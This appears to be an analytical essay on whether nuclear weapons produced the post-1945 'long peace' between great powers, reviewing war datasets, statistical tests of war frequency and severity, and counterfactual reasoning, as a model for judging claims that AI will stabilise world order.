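# Can we know whether a powerful technology stabilised world order? The nuclear peace debate and claims about AI

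## The long peace and the claim that the bomb produced it

The long peace is the absence of full-scale war between great powers since the Second World War ended in 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts as one. A great power is a state with the military reach to shape security beyond its own region. Great powers fought each other repeatedly before 1945, and nearly all of them fought in each of the two world wars. Since then, the United States, the Soviet Union and its successor Russia, China, Britain and France have fought many wars, mostly against much weaker opponents. They have also had several crises with each other that might have ended in war, and historians and political scientists disagree about why none did. The best-known explanation is nuclear weapons, which the United States used twice against Japan in August 1945 and which no state has used in war since.

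By September 2025 the world had gone eighty years without great-power war, which Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, calls the longest such stretch in modern history. It had also gone eighty years without another nuclear strike, which he thinks nobody in 1945 would have believed possible (Mecklin, 2025, *Harvard’s Graham Allison on the second Trump administration*). Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, cite two shorter gaps that the political scientist Charles Kegley had singled out, thirty-three years from 1815 to 1848 and forty-three from 1871 to 1914. They add that the ranking changes if only wars involving all the great powers and many other states count. By that measure, the gap between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War lasted ninety-nine years, and the present one will not match it until 2044.

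The phrase "long peace" comes from the American historian John Lewis Gaddis, who used it in a 1986 article in the journal *International Security*. He wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of great-power stability. *What Realists Get Wrong About the 'Long Peace'*, in International Policy Digest, reproduces passages in which Gaddis concedes that this is not what most people mean by "peace". He answers that the contemporaries of Metternich and Bismarck might not have called their own times peaceful either, though historians now do. His 1987 book, which E-International Relations quotes, lists the devastating limited wars, revolutions, and ethnic and religious violence that the label leaves out. He used "peace" to mean that the system of states had remained stable despite this violence.

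Gaddis credited other causes besides the bomb, including satellite reconnaissance, and History News Network quotes him as saying that the postwar nations "lucked into" an order based on the realities of power. Much of his account depended on the balance between two superpowers, an idea that was partly tested when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, ending that balance. The theorist John Mearsheimer, who also credited the balance, had predicted in 1990 that major crises and even wars in Europe would become much more likely. International Policy Digest notes that three decades then passed without a great-power war. The peace continued without the balance while the weapons remained, which slightly supports the view that the weapons helped keep it, but trade and the institutions of the postwar order remained too.

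These claims concern war between great powers, not war in general. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a survey of the data and the theories, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war as a whole may not have. *The Scourge of War* (2026), a review essay on why wars happen, notes that 2022 and 2023 were the most violent years since the Cold War ended.

### Which wars count

A great-power war is a war with at least one great power on each side. Which states count as great powers, and how much fighting counts as a war, are matters of convention. Many researchers take both from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of conflicts since 1816, which counts an interstate war once battle deaths reach a thousand. Its great powers after 1945 are the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain and France, joined by China in 1950 and again by Germany and Japan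 in 1991. Using this list, Siverson and Ward find ten great-power wars since 1816, roughly one every two decades, the last of which was the Korean War.

American forces went to Korea in 1950 to defend the South against an invasion from the North, and they fought Chinese troops from late that year until the armistice of July 1953. By any ordinary standard this was a war between great powers. J. David Singer, who founded the Correlates of War project, avoided counting it as one by questioning whether China was a great power yet, and by limiting his account of the long peace to a "central system" that in practice meant the two superpowers and their European allies. Siverson and Ward object that Singer's own handbook had dropped the distinction between central and peripheral states for the years after 1920. They also treat the Korean War as equivalent to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, including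 in its location. If Korea doesn't count as a great-power war, the Russo-Japanese War probably shouldn't either, and then the years from 1871 to 1914 were also a long peace.

The choice of start date matters a good deal. Siverson and Ward add up the months that each pair of great powers spent at war. They get 78 for 1816 to 1913 and 99 for 1947 to 2000, and all 99 come from the Korean War. Dating the peace from 1953 seems more honest, and it weakens the nuclear explanation less than one might think, because China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964. The war shows that two great powers could fight when only one of them had nuclear weapons, but not whether they would have fought if both had.

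In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese border troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and further clashes followed over the summer. Siverson and Ward's tables still list the two countries as at peace in every year from 1950 to 2000, so the fighting did not qualify as a war. The same tables count Changkufeng, a 1938 border battle between Soviet and Japanese troops, among the ten great-power wars. The two cases differ mainly in the number of dead. Some threshold is necessary, but this one excludes a direct fight between two nuclear-armed great powers. Both sides of the nuclear debate can cite the 1969 clashes, because nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting but may have kept it from escalating.

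Russia's war in Ukraine also falls outside the definition, in this case because Ukraine is not a great power. The size of the war makes no difference. In November 2026 two news organisations published death tolls from the same leaked database of Russia's statistics agency. Euronews' *At least 490,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, data leak reveals* (2026) gives a lower figure than Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), which also counts missing soldiers, many of whom are probably dead. On either figure, this war is deadlier than several of the nineteenth-century wars on the list of ten. It was by then in its fifth year, and the talks had little prospect of ending it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Hold New Round of U.S.-Mediated Peace Talks* (2026).

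Outside help for Ukraine complicates the case. NATO states armed Ukraine, the United States let it fire long-range American missiles at targets in Russia, and Britain allowed the same with its own. In September 2022 American intelligence agencies reported that Vladimir Putin was seriously considering using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. *The Scourge of War* judges that the war moved the United States and Russia closer to direct confrontation. The long peace therefore survived the war in Ukraine by definition, but the definition misses an important change between 2021 and 2023. Some writers use "the long peace" to mean the absence of interstate war in Europe, and in that sense it was over by February 2022 at the latest.

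### Deterrence and the second strike

To deter an opponent is to keep it from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The opponent has to believe that the threatened punishment could happen and probably would.

Nuclear weapons can do enormous damage, but only if they survive long enough to be used. Suppose that state A has a hundred missiles and state B can destroy all of them in a surprise attack. A's threat to retaliate is then empty, because it would have no missiles left. B has what strategists call a first-strike capability. In a crisis, both states have a reason to shoot early, B because it might win outright and A because it must use its missiles or lose them. Now suppose that A puts twenty of the missiles on submarines that B cannot find. B can still attack, but A can fire those twenty missiles in return. A now has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate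 with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If B has one too, neither gains by striking first, and both can wait while diplomats talk.

The British historian Lawrence Freedman, in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015), dates mutual assured destruction between the superpowers to the mid-1960s, by which time each could plainly eliminate the other as a modern industrial state. He stresses that nobody chose it as a policy. Both sides had looked for ways to disarm the other, but the technology happened to favour retaliation.

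Wars before the bomb also ruined whole countries, though the losers usually fared worst. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four recent books on nuclear strategy, argues that nuclear weapons are new because two states with second-strike forces cannot win a nuclear war against each other, whatever else they do. The theory that builds on this claim is called the nuclear revolution.

It is less obvious why any of this should prevent a conventional war, since a threat to answer an invasion with mutual suicide is hard to believe. The usual reply comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose ideas shaped American nuclear strategy. He argued that serious fighting between nuclear states could get out of hand even if no leader intended a nuclear war, and that this small chance of annihilation can frighten people who would not believe a deliberate threat. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an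 essay on Schelling's legacy, points out a tension between his support for arms control, which he hoped would make unintended war less likely, and his advice to President Kennedy in the same year, 1961, on how to exploit the risk of such a war to put pressure on Moscow over Berlin. The risk must be real to make leaders cautious, and a real risk sometimes comes true. Freedman, who believes that the bomb did help keep the peace, draws the same conclusion and does not expect this kind of peace to last indefinitely.

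Some people who say that nuclear weapons kept the peace mean only that the weapons deter nuclear strikes. Others mean that states with the bomb avoid fighting in general, even against states without it. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of books by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, treats a version between these two as the theory's core prediction, that nuclear war and major conventional war are unlikely between states whose arsenals can survive an attack. These scholars concede this point, though they reject much of the rest of the theory, including its prediction that arms races would end. Agreement from critics carries some weight, but it does not test the prediction.

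Critics who give the bomb no credit for the long peace often attack the broadest version of the claim. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who explains the decline of violence by moral and civilising progress, cites Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, which Britain's nuclear weapons did not prevent. Freedman replies that the Argentine junta expected no military response, and that Britain had not tried to deter an invasion because its government did not realise it needed to. He thinks the question is whether nuclear weapons prevented some wars or kept them small, not whether wars still happen despite them. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim to a handful of pairs of states, which leaves few cases on which to test it.

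Theorists also disagree about when the bomb's pacifying effect begins. Some think it begins once both sides have the bomb, others once both can deliver it, and others only once both have a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If peace between the superpowers required a mutual second strike, something else must explain the almost two decades of peace before both sides had one.

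Nuclear weapons are one of several possible explanations for the long peace. According to the nuclear account, fear of retaliation made leaders unwilling to start wars they would once have risked. Trade may instead have kept the peace by making war with a customer or supplier cost more than conquest could bring in. Mueller (2020), who doubts that the bomb was needed, attributes the peace to norms, specifically a general aversion to international war. The peace may also be due to chance, since great-power wars were never frequent and a gap this long might occur even if their causes had not changed. Freedman uses two broader categories, a "coercive" peace based on fear and a "normative" one based on changed attitudes, and says that the two are compatible.

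### What "stabilised" can mean

Even if the bomb did make a difference, saying that it stabilised world order leaves open what improved. Nuclear strategists have argued over "strategic stability" since the 1950s, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes the analyst James Acton as saying that the concept's proponents never settled on a single definition. Roughly, they had in mind a balance of forces in which neither side gains by striking first. That definition is about weapons, but a claim about world order is about what happens to people and states, and there "stability" can mean at least four different things.

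Wars may begin less often, as measured by the onset rate, which is the average number of wars of a given kind that begin per year. Wars may also be smaller. Crises may be less likely to escalate, so that a larger share end in a settlement. And expected harm may be lower. This is the average number of deaths per year, calculated by multiplying the yearly probability of each possible war by its death toll and adding up the results.

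Great-power wars can become rarer while expected deaths rise. If great powers with only conventional weapons fought one war every 50 years, and each war killed 20 million people, deaths would average 400,000 a year. If the same powers had nuclear weapons and fought only once in 500 years, but that war killed 1 billion people, deaths would average 2 million a year, five times as many, even though wars were a tenth as frequent. For the weapons to break even on deaths, the nuclear war would have to come no more than once in 2,500 years. Yet most generations in the nuclear world would never see a great-power war, and would have what would look like excellent evidence that the weapons were beneficial.

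The numbers are invented, but real wars also vary widely in size. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* says that few wars cause more than a million casualties, while an all-out war between today's great powers could kill far more people than the Second World War did. When a few very large wars account for most deaths, the number of wars is a poor guide to how many people die in them.

Nuclear weapons can also make each crisis less likely to escalate while making crises more frequent. Under what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, rivals who trust each other not to start a nuclear war may feel freer to provoke each other below that level. Suppose a rivalry without the bomb produces ten crises in half a century, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war, and the same rivalry with the bomb produces forty, each with a 2 per cent chance. Each crisis is safer with the bomb,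 but the expected number of wars rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Nobody knows whether real crises follow these proportions, and according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the answer depends on prior beliefs about how easily fighting gets out of control.

American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998) argues that nuclear weapons kept Cold War crises from escalating but probably also prolonged the Cold War, which is a less welcome kind of stability. On this reading, the Soviet side had suffered enough setbacks by the early 1960s that one might have expected the contest to end.

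### The exact form of the claim

The central claim in the nuclear dispute is that great-power wars began at a lower rate after 1945 than they would have without nuclear weapons. Someone can accept this and still believe that expected harm rose, or that trade and norms lowered the rate further. The claim also does not require the rate to have reached zero. Claims that AI will steady or upset world order have the same form. Each compares the rate in a world with AI to the rate in the same world without it, and only one of those worlds can ever be observed. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that analysts already judge AI by whether it aids or undermines stability. The ambiguities of that word therefore affect claims about AI too.

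The words "than it would have been" introduce a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Nobody has seen the decades after 1945 without the bomb. Historians can find out why a war began from the orders, minutes and letters of the people who began it, but a war that never began may leave no such records. Even where a leader did hold back, the papers may not show which of several fears decided it. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls the absence of thermonuclear war "the most important nonevent in human history" and says its cause remains unknown despite all the confident theories.

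Comparing the years before and after 1945 can mislead because of confounders. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can create a false appearance of causation. The result of the Second World War is a likely confounder. It left two states with the means to build large nuclear arsenals, and it also removed Germany, Japan and Italy from the ranks of the great powers. Siverson and Ward list eight great powers in 1913, which makes twenty-eight pairs that could have gone to war with each other, and four in 1947, which makes six. Fewer pairs mean fewer opportunities for war, with or without nuclear weapons, and a simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute that effect to the weapons.

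Evidence can favour one hypothesis without settling the matter. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, as the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that, in the two invented worlds, wars begin at random at a constant average rate. If that rate is one war per 50 years, the probability of eighty years without a war is e<sup>−80/50</sup>, about 20 per cent. If it is one per 500 years, the probability is e<sup>−80/500</sup>, about 85 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over four in favour of the lower rate. A person who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 80 per cent confident in the lower one.

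Whether the bomb or trade lowered the rate of great-power war to one in 500 years, eighty years of peace had an 85 per cent chance of happening. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore one, and it stays at one however long the peace lasts. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as what leaders feared when they backed away from a war, or whether great powers without the bomb also stopped fighting.

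## Could chance alone explain the absence of great-power war?

According to the chance explanation, the mechanism that produced wars before 1945 is still running and happens to have produced a quiet stretch. The long peace can still have causes under this explanation. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compares war to a faulty drinks machine that sometimes delivers a can and sometimes doesn't. The machine is entirely mechanical, but its results look random to customers because they can't see the mechanism. Researchers test the chance explanation by calculating how often an unchanged mechanism would produce a stretch as quiet as the one since 1945.

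### Richardson's model

Most of them start from the work of the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who made two claims about the interstate wars of 1820 to 1945.

The first claim is about when wars begin. Richardson thought that they follow a Poisson process, the pattern already assumed for the two invented worlds. In such a process, every year carries the same risk of a new war, however long peace has lasted, and at an average of λ wars per year the probability of t years without a new war is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

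The second claim is that the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. The probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>, at least above some minimum size, and a larger α makes large wars rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) estimates α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability that a war exceeds size x is then proportional to x<sup>−0.53</sup>, so about three in ten of the wars that reach 100,000 deaths go on to reach a million, and about three in ten of those reach ten million.

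Clauset uses people's heights to show how strange such a distribution is. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order would see very short people for a long time and might conclude that Americans were tiny. Measuring a single giant would then raise the average sharply.

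In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) put the median interstate war since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at more than 16 million. They trace the largest wars to escalation. In civil wars between 1946 and 2008, the death toll was about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor, and the few interstate wars in their data showed a similar pattern. A few such jumps can turn an ordinary war into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down again, but Clauset and colleagues find that interstate wars carry a persistent risk of further escalation.

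With sizes like these, long stretches without a huge war are normal. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) explain this in *On the Decline of War*, although they think war probably has declined. In their data, 362 wars began between 1816 and 1945, and two of them were at least as large as the First World War. If each of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 had the same 2-in-362 chance of growing that large, there was a 31 per cent chance that none would. The risk of a third world war could therefore have stayed the same after 1945, even though no war since then has come close to that size.

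### Clauset's test

Clauset asked whether the wars since 1945 fit a stationary model, in which the rules that generate wars do not change over time. He used the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003, and first checked that Richardson's two claims hold for the whole period. Both the timing and the sizes of the wars were consistent with the model, though the sizes fitted better.

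He then defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Between 1823 and 1939 there were 19 large wars, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Between 1940 and 2003 there were only five, one every 12.8 years.

Clauset simulated alternative histories to see whether this difference needed explaining. He kept the 95 starting dates but gave each war a new size, picked at random from the 95 real sizes, so that no period had a built-in tendency towards larger wars. In 62 per cent of these histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five large wars or fewer. A burst of violence like the one from 1914 to 1939 was less common but still occurred in 11 per cent.

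Clauset also calculated how long the pattern would have to last to be statistically significant. Researchers usually call a result significant if one at least as extreme would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time had nothing changed. If large wars keep beginning once every 12.8 years, the pattern would have to last about a century from 2003 to pass that threshold. It would have passed only a few decades sooner with no large wars after 2003, a possibility the war in Ukraine has already ruled out.

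The 62 per cent is the probability of a quiet stretch somewhere in the 181 years, not of one after 1940 in particular. If large wars had continued at their pre-1940 rate, about ten would have been expected in the next 64 years, and a Poisson process with that average produces five or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time. Clauset's question is the right one for somebody who noticed the quiet first and then wondered about it, because a long record nearly always contains something that looks odd. Somebody who had a reason to expect a change in 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, can fairly ask about the later period alone. But the 5 per cent makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the earlier rate as known exactly, when that rate is estimated from 19 wars, more than half of them in a single generation.

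Clauset allows that something may have changed, but writes that any change cannot have been dramatic. He attributes the long wait before a change could be detected partly to the small number of large wars. Spagat and van Weezel think that people have read too much into results like his. They point out that the record is also consistent with the idea that wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. They add that if another hundred quiet years would refute the stationary model, fifty should already count somewhat against it. Both points seem right to methodologists of any school, since the 5 per cent threshold is only a convention.

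Braumoeller reached conclusions similar to Clauset's. He measured how often states use force relative to their opportunities to do so, because pairs of states such as Bolivia and Botswana have little to fight about, and most states could not reach each other anyway. These opportunities have become scarcer as large empires have broken up into smaller, weaker and more distant states. After accounting for this, he found that states were as willing to fight as ever. His 2019 book *Only the Dead* examines whether wars have become less deadly. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, a teaching text that reworks his analysis, he found no good evidence that they have, whether he counted total deaths or divided them by the population of the world or of the countries at war.

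### Evidence for a change around 1950

Clauset compared the years before and after one date. Other researchers have estimated the date from the data by searching for a change point, the moment at which the distribution of war sizes most plausibly shifted. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) did this for the same 95 wars and found 1950 to be the most likely change point. According to Science Norway, Nygård says that the wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it.

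The date of the change is quite uncertain. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort in which the clearest change came in 1965. Hjort told Apollon, a research magazine, that 1950 was the best guess but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. This range covers the first American bomb, the first Soviet bomb and the arrival of mutual assured destruction, so the result is not much help in choosing between versions of the nuclear theory.

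Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several change points. Adding a change point always improves the fit a little, so their method penalises each one, and they put most trust in dates that appeared under two different penalties. They first tested the method on artificial data with known change points. In the real data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less consistently in the 1830s and in 1994. They found none in a set of conflicts between non-state groups, which is some reassurance that the method does not find changes in all data.

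The dates 1910 and 1950 lie on either side of the world wars, so perhaps it is the violence between them that needs a special explanation, and the decades since 1950 are partly a return to normal. Siverson and Ward similarly describe relations among the great powers as generally peaceful since 1815, apart from the years 1914 to 1945. This weakens the nuclear explanation, since the bomb cannot explain why the great powers seldom fought in the nineteenth century. But the bomb might still have prevented a third world war.

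Both teams looked for changes in the sizes of wars. Fagan and colleagues used the dates only to put the wars in order. Such a test would not detect a fall in how often wars began if the wars that did begin were as large as before.

### Deaths, populations and the list of wars

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count the dead. Spagat and van Weezel include civil wars and divide each war's battle deaths by the world population at the time. By this measure the First World War killed 499 people per 100,000 and the Second World War 781, while the next largest, the American Civil War, killed 52. They then test, for each possible size, whether wars at least that large became a smaller share of all wars.

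Splitting the record at 1945 gives results that lean towards a decline but never reach the 5 per cent threshold, while splitting it at 1950 gives many that do. The 1950 split moves the second phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War, two of the deadliest wars since 1816, from the later period into the earlier one. This weakens the result as evidence about nuclear weapons, because both wars took place after Hiroshima. The Korean War was also the last war between great powers, and starting the later period just after the last such war is bound to make that period look more peaceful.

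The adjustment for population matters even more than the date. Spagat and van Weezel say they get nothing like their results without it. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) estimated the probability of a decline for every possible starting year, averaged over wars of different sizes. The probability never rises above 37 per cent with raw deaths, but with deaths per head of world population it reaches at least 66 per cent from 1940 onwards, and the most likely turning point is 1947.

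Adjusting war deaths for world population measures the risk to an ordinary person. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, compare it to the murder rate. In 2018 India had twelve times as many murders as El Salvador, but an Indian was far less likely to be murdered. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen should become deadlier if Canada's population doubles. Since the world's population has grown so much, the division nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed. It makes sense to adjust when asking how dangerous the world is to live in. But world population has little to do with whether the bomb made great powers less likely to start wars with each other, so for that question it makes sense to count the wars.

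Deaths can also fall for reasons unrelated to willingness to fight. *Is War Less Deadly?* reports the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's argument that better medicine has raised the number of soldiers wounded for each one killed from three to about ten. A war that would have killed 30,000 soldiers in 1870 might therefore kill far fewer today with the same amount of fighting. Spagat and colleagues accept this, but regard it as part of the explanation for the decline, not an objection to it. This is reasonable if the question is how many people die in wars, but it doesn't show whether leaders have become more cautious.

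Spagat and colleagues also think the Correlates of War list is unsuitable for the purpose. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, after both Opium Wars. The list also begins after the Napoleonic Wars and roughly doubles the death toll of the Iran-Iraq War of 1980–88. Most of these flaws make the past look more peaceful than it was, or the present more violent.

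They instead use Project Mars, a newer dataset compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall. It covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, including wars in which one side was not a state. Wars began more often in the nineteenth century than in any other period in Project Mars, although the Correlates of War data show the lowest rate for that century. About 1.34 wars began per year from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, 82 wars would have been expected in the next 61 years, but only 49 began. If wars had continued to follow a Poisson process with the same rate, the probability of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars that killed more soldiers than the median of 4,178, the corresponding probability is about 3 per cent.

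This is strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent, but not that the largest ones did. In the Project Mars data, ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed began in the 151 years up to 1950, and four began in the 61 years after it, which is about one every fifteen years in both periods. Some of the overall decline may reflect the end of colonial conquest. Colonial conquest produced many of the wars that the older list leaves out, and nuclear weapons probably did little to stop it.

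Spagat and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear result for large wars to low statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. They calculate that even for wars above the median size, a test would have less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in the onset rate. For rarer wars the chance is lower still.

Researchers also dispute whether war sizes follow a power law at all. *Is War Less Deadly?* notes that several now prefer other distributions, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution also gives many small wars and a few very large ones, but the probability of an enormous war shrinks faster with size. In *The Decline of Conventional War*, Spagat complains that people who see no change are extrapolating curves far beyond any war since 1945, and that several curves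 fit the data equally well but imply different chances of another world war. If enormous wars are less likely than the power law implies, it is less surprising that none has happened since 1945, but more surprising that two happened in the thirty years before.

### Great-power wars are a different record

All these tests have a more basic limitation, because they cover all interstate wars, or an even broader set, whereas the long peace concerns only wars between great powers. Siverson and Ward list ten great-power wars, only about a tenth of the interstate wars that the Correlates of War project counts. If great-power wars had stopped completely in 1945 while wars elsewhere became slightly more common, the total might hardly have changed. Clauset suggests that peace among mostly European powers may indeed have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. His result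 is therefore compatible with nuclear weapons having a large effect on the few states that had them.

In 1991 the political scientist Jack Levy estimated, from the record of the previous five centuries, that the great powers had a probability of about 0.005 of avoiding war with each other for the forty-four years from 1945 to 1989. Siverson and Ward quote this figure but think it greatly overstates how rare the long peace was. A Poisson process gives 0.005 for forty-four years only if wars occur at a rate of about twelve per century. Siverson and Ward's own list has about five per century since 1816, and at that rate the probability is e<sup>−2.2</sup>, or 11 per cent. The probability is therefore about 1 in 200 or 1 in 9, depending on which centuries one uses to estimate the rate of war.

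Siverson and Ward get an even higher probability by looking at each pair of great powers separately. About a third of the years that pairs spent at peace began an unbroken 42-year run of peace. The United States and Russia have never fought a war with each other, even before either had nuclear weapons. But one pair of great powers is much more likely to stay at peace for 42 years than all of them are at once, and people find the period since 1945 remarkable because all of them did.

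Siverson and Ward's averages also allow a rough estimate of how much having fewer pairs of great powers after 1945 would lower the rate of war. The number of pairs averaged 19.9 between 1871 and 1913 and 11.8 between 1947 and 2000. If each pair had the same risk of war in both periods, a rate of five wars per century would fall to about three. Clauset warns against relying on such adjustments because pairs of states do not go to war independently of each other. In each world war, for example, one quarrel drew in nearly every great power.

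### What eighty-one quiet years are worth

By late 2026, eighty-one years had passed since the end of the Second World War. Suppose great-power wars had previously begun at a rate of two per century, as the two world wars might suggest. The expected number in eighty-one years would be 1.62, and the probability of none would be e<sup>−1.62</sup>, about 0.20. If something had halved the rate to one per century, the probability of none would be e<sup>−0.81</sup>, about 0.44, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the halved rate over the original rate is only 2.2. If something had abolished such wars entirely, eighty-one years without one would be certain, and the ratio would still be only about 5.

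These are weak results for such a long peace. Someone who began by thinking that a halved rate and an unchanged one were equally likely should end up only about 69 per cent confident that the rate had halved, or about 88 per cent if the earlier rate was five per century. The table gives the results for both rates and for the twelve per century that Levy's figure implies, along with the effect of starting the count in 1953, at the end of the Korean War.

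| Earlier rate per century | Years without war | Probability if the rate is unchanged | Likelihood ratio for a halved rate | Likelihood ratio for abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 (since 1945) | 20% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 73 (since 1953) | 23% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 81 (since 1945) | 1.7% | 7.6 | 57 |
| 5 | 73 (since 1953) | 2.6% | 6.2 | 38 |
| 12 | 81 (since 1945) | 0.006% | 129 | about 17,000 |
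| 12 | 73 (since 1953) | 0.016% | 80 | about 6,400 |

The choice of start date makes little difference, but the assumed rate of earlier wars can make the absence of war since then look like unremarkable luck or close to impossible by chance. That rate depends on which wars one counts. Nine of Siverson and Ward's ten wars began before 1945, which is about seven per century. Leaving out the two border battles between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1938 and 1939 lowers the rate to a little over five, and counting only wars on the scale of the world wars lowers it to one or two. Extending the record further back, as one study of Western European great-power wars does to 1495, adds wars between states that increasingly differ from those of 1945.

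The start date and the earlier rate also have to match. A rate of five per century includes fairly small wars, and by that standard Korea was a great-power war, so there has been one in the eighty-one years since 1945. An unchanged rate of five per century would produce one war or none about 9 per cent of the time, which is well short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The likelihood ratio favouring a halved rate over an unchanged one falls from 7.6 to 3.8, and the idea that the bomb abolished great-power war in 1945 is false. Starting the count in 1953 avoids these problems only by leaving out Korea. That is fair if the proposed cause began to work in about 1953, as it might have if peace requires both sides to have nuclear weapons, but not if it began in August 1945.

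Significance tests work poorly with so few wars. If the earlier rate was two per century, eighty-one years without one cannot pass the 5 per cent threshold, because an unchanged rate would produce such a run 20 per cent of the time. The test therefore could not detect any effect of the bomb, however large. At five per century, eighty-one years without a war would pass, but if the rate had halved, the chance of such a run would be only 13 per cent. The same arithmetic explains Braumoeller's claim that the world must wait 150 years after the last major war to know whether anything has changed. At two wars per century, the probability of 150 years without one is e<sup>−3</sup>, almost exactly 5 per cent. At one per century, the lower end of his estimate, the wait would be 300 years.

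All of these probabilities assume that wars begin independently and at a constant rate, which is doubtful for the great powers. Four of the ten wars since 1816 began between 1853 and 1870, and three more began in 1938 and 1939. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive armed conflicts within the same pair of states, including threats and clashes short of war. The gaps followed a power law up to about 55 years, so very long ones were more common than a Poisson process would produce. This may be partly because the data mix hostile pairs with friendly ones. If great-power wars cluster, long gaps between clusters are less surprising than the table suggests, and chance becomes a somewhat better explanation. Survival also complicates the inference, because a large enough nuclear war would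 have left nobody to count the years of peace.

It seems more likely than not that the onset rate of great-power war has fallen, but the evidence from counting wars is modest, and its strength depends mostly on which earlier rate is used for comparison. A longer peace would strengthen that evidence but would not show what caused the fall. Spagat and colleagues, who are confident that conventional war declined after 1950, connect the change to the Korean War. They draw on historians and political scientists who argue that the superpowers learned from the war how dangerous it was to try to overturn the status quo by force, and that the war led Washington to take the idea of limited war seriously. They also mention decolonisation, United Nations peacekeeping and the end of the Cold War as later influences. But the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and the Korean War transformed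 NATO, which was also founded in 1949. Even if statisticians could date the fall to exactly 1950, nuclear weapons, NATO and the lessons of Korea would explain the timing equally well.

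## The world without the bomb as a counterfactual

Researchers cannot use dates to separate the effects of nuclear weapons, NATO and the lessons of Korea, so they have to ask what would have happened without one of them. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that there are only two ways to answer this without experiments. A researcher can look for similar real cases that lack the suspected cause, or imagine the same case without the cause and argue about how events would have gone.

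Anyone who says that the bomb kept the peace, or that it didn't, is relying on an imagined world without the bomb, whether or not they describe it. This is partly because there are too few real cases to test the claim. Statisticians take the number of cases, subtract the number of possible causes, and subtract one more. If the result is negative, the data cannot show what caused what. The long peace is a single case with at least four candidate causes, so the result is minus four or lower. Fearon notes that cases from before 1945 are little help, because none of them involved nuclear weapons.

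*What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, a review article from 2000, argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence. That seems right for a decision that a president might easily have made differently, but it is less reassuring when the counterfactual covers forty years of world politics.

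### What makes an imagined world usable

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed rules for telling useful counterfactuals from idle ones, which Jack Levy later revised. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) explains that the hypothetical change has to be clear. "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914" could mean that the assassin missed, that he killed the archduke's wife instead, or that nobody tried to kill the archduke. Austria might have responded differently in each case.

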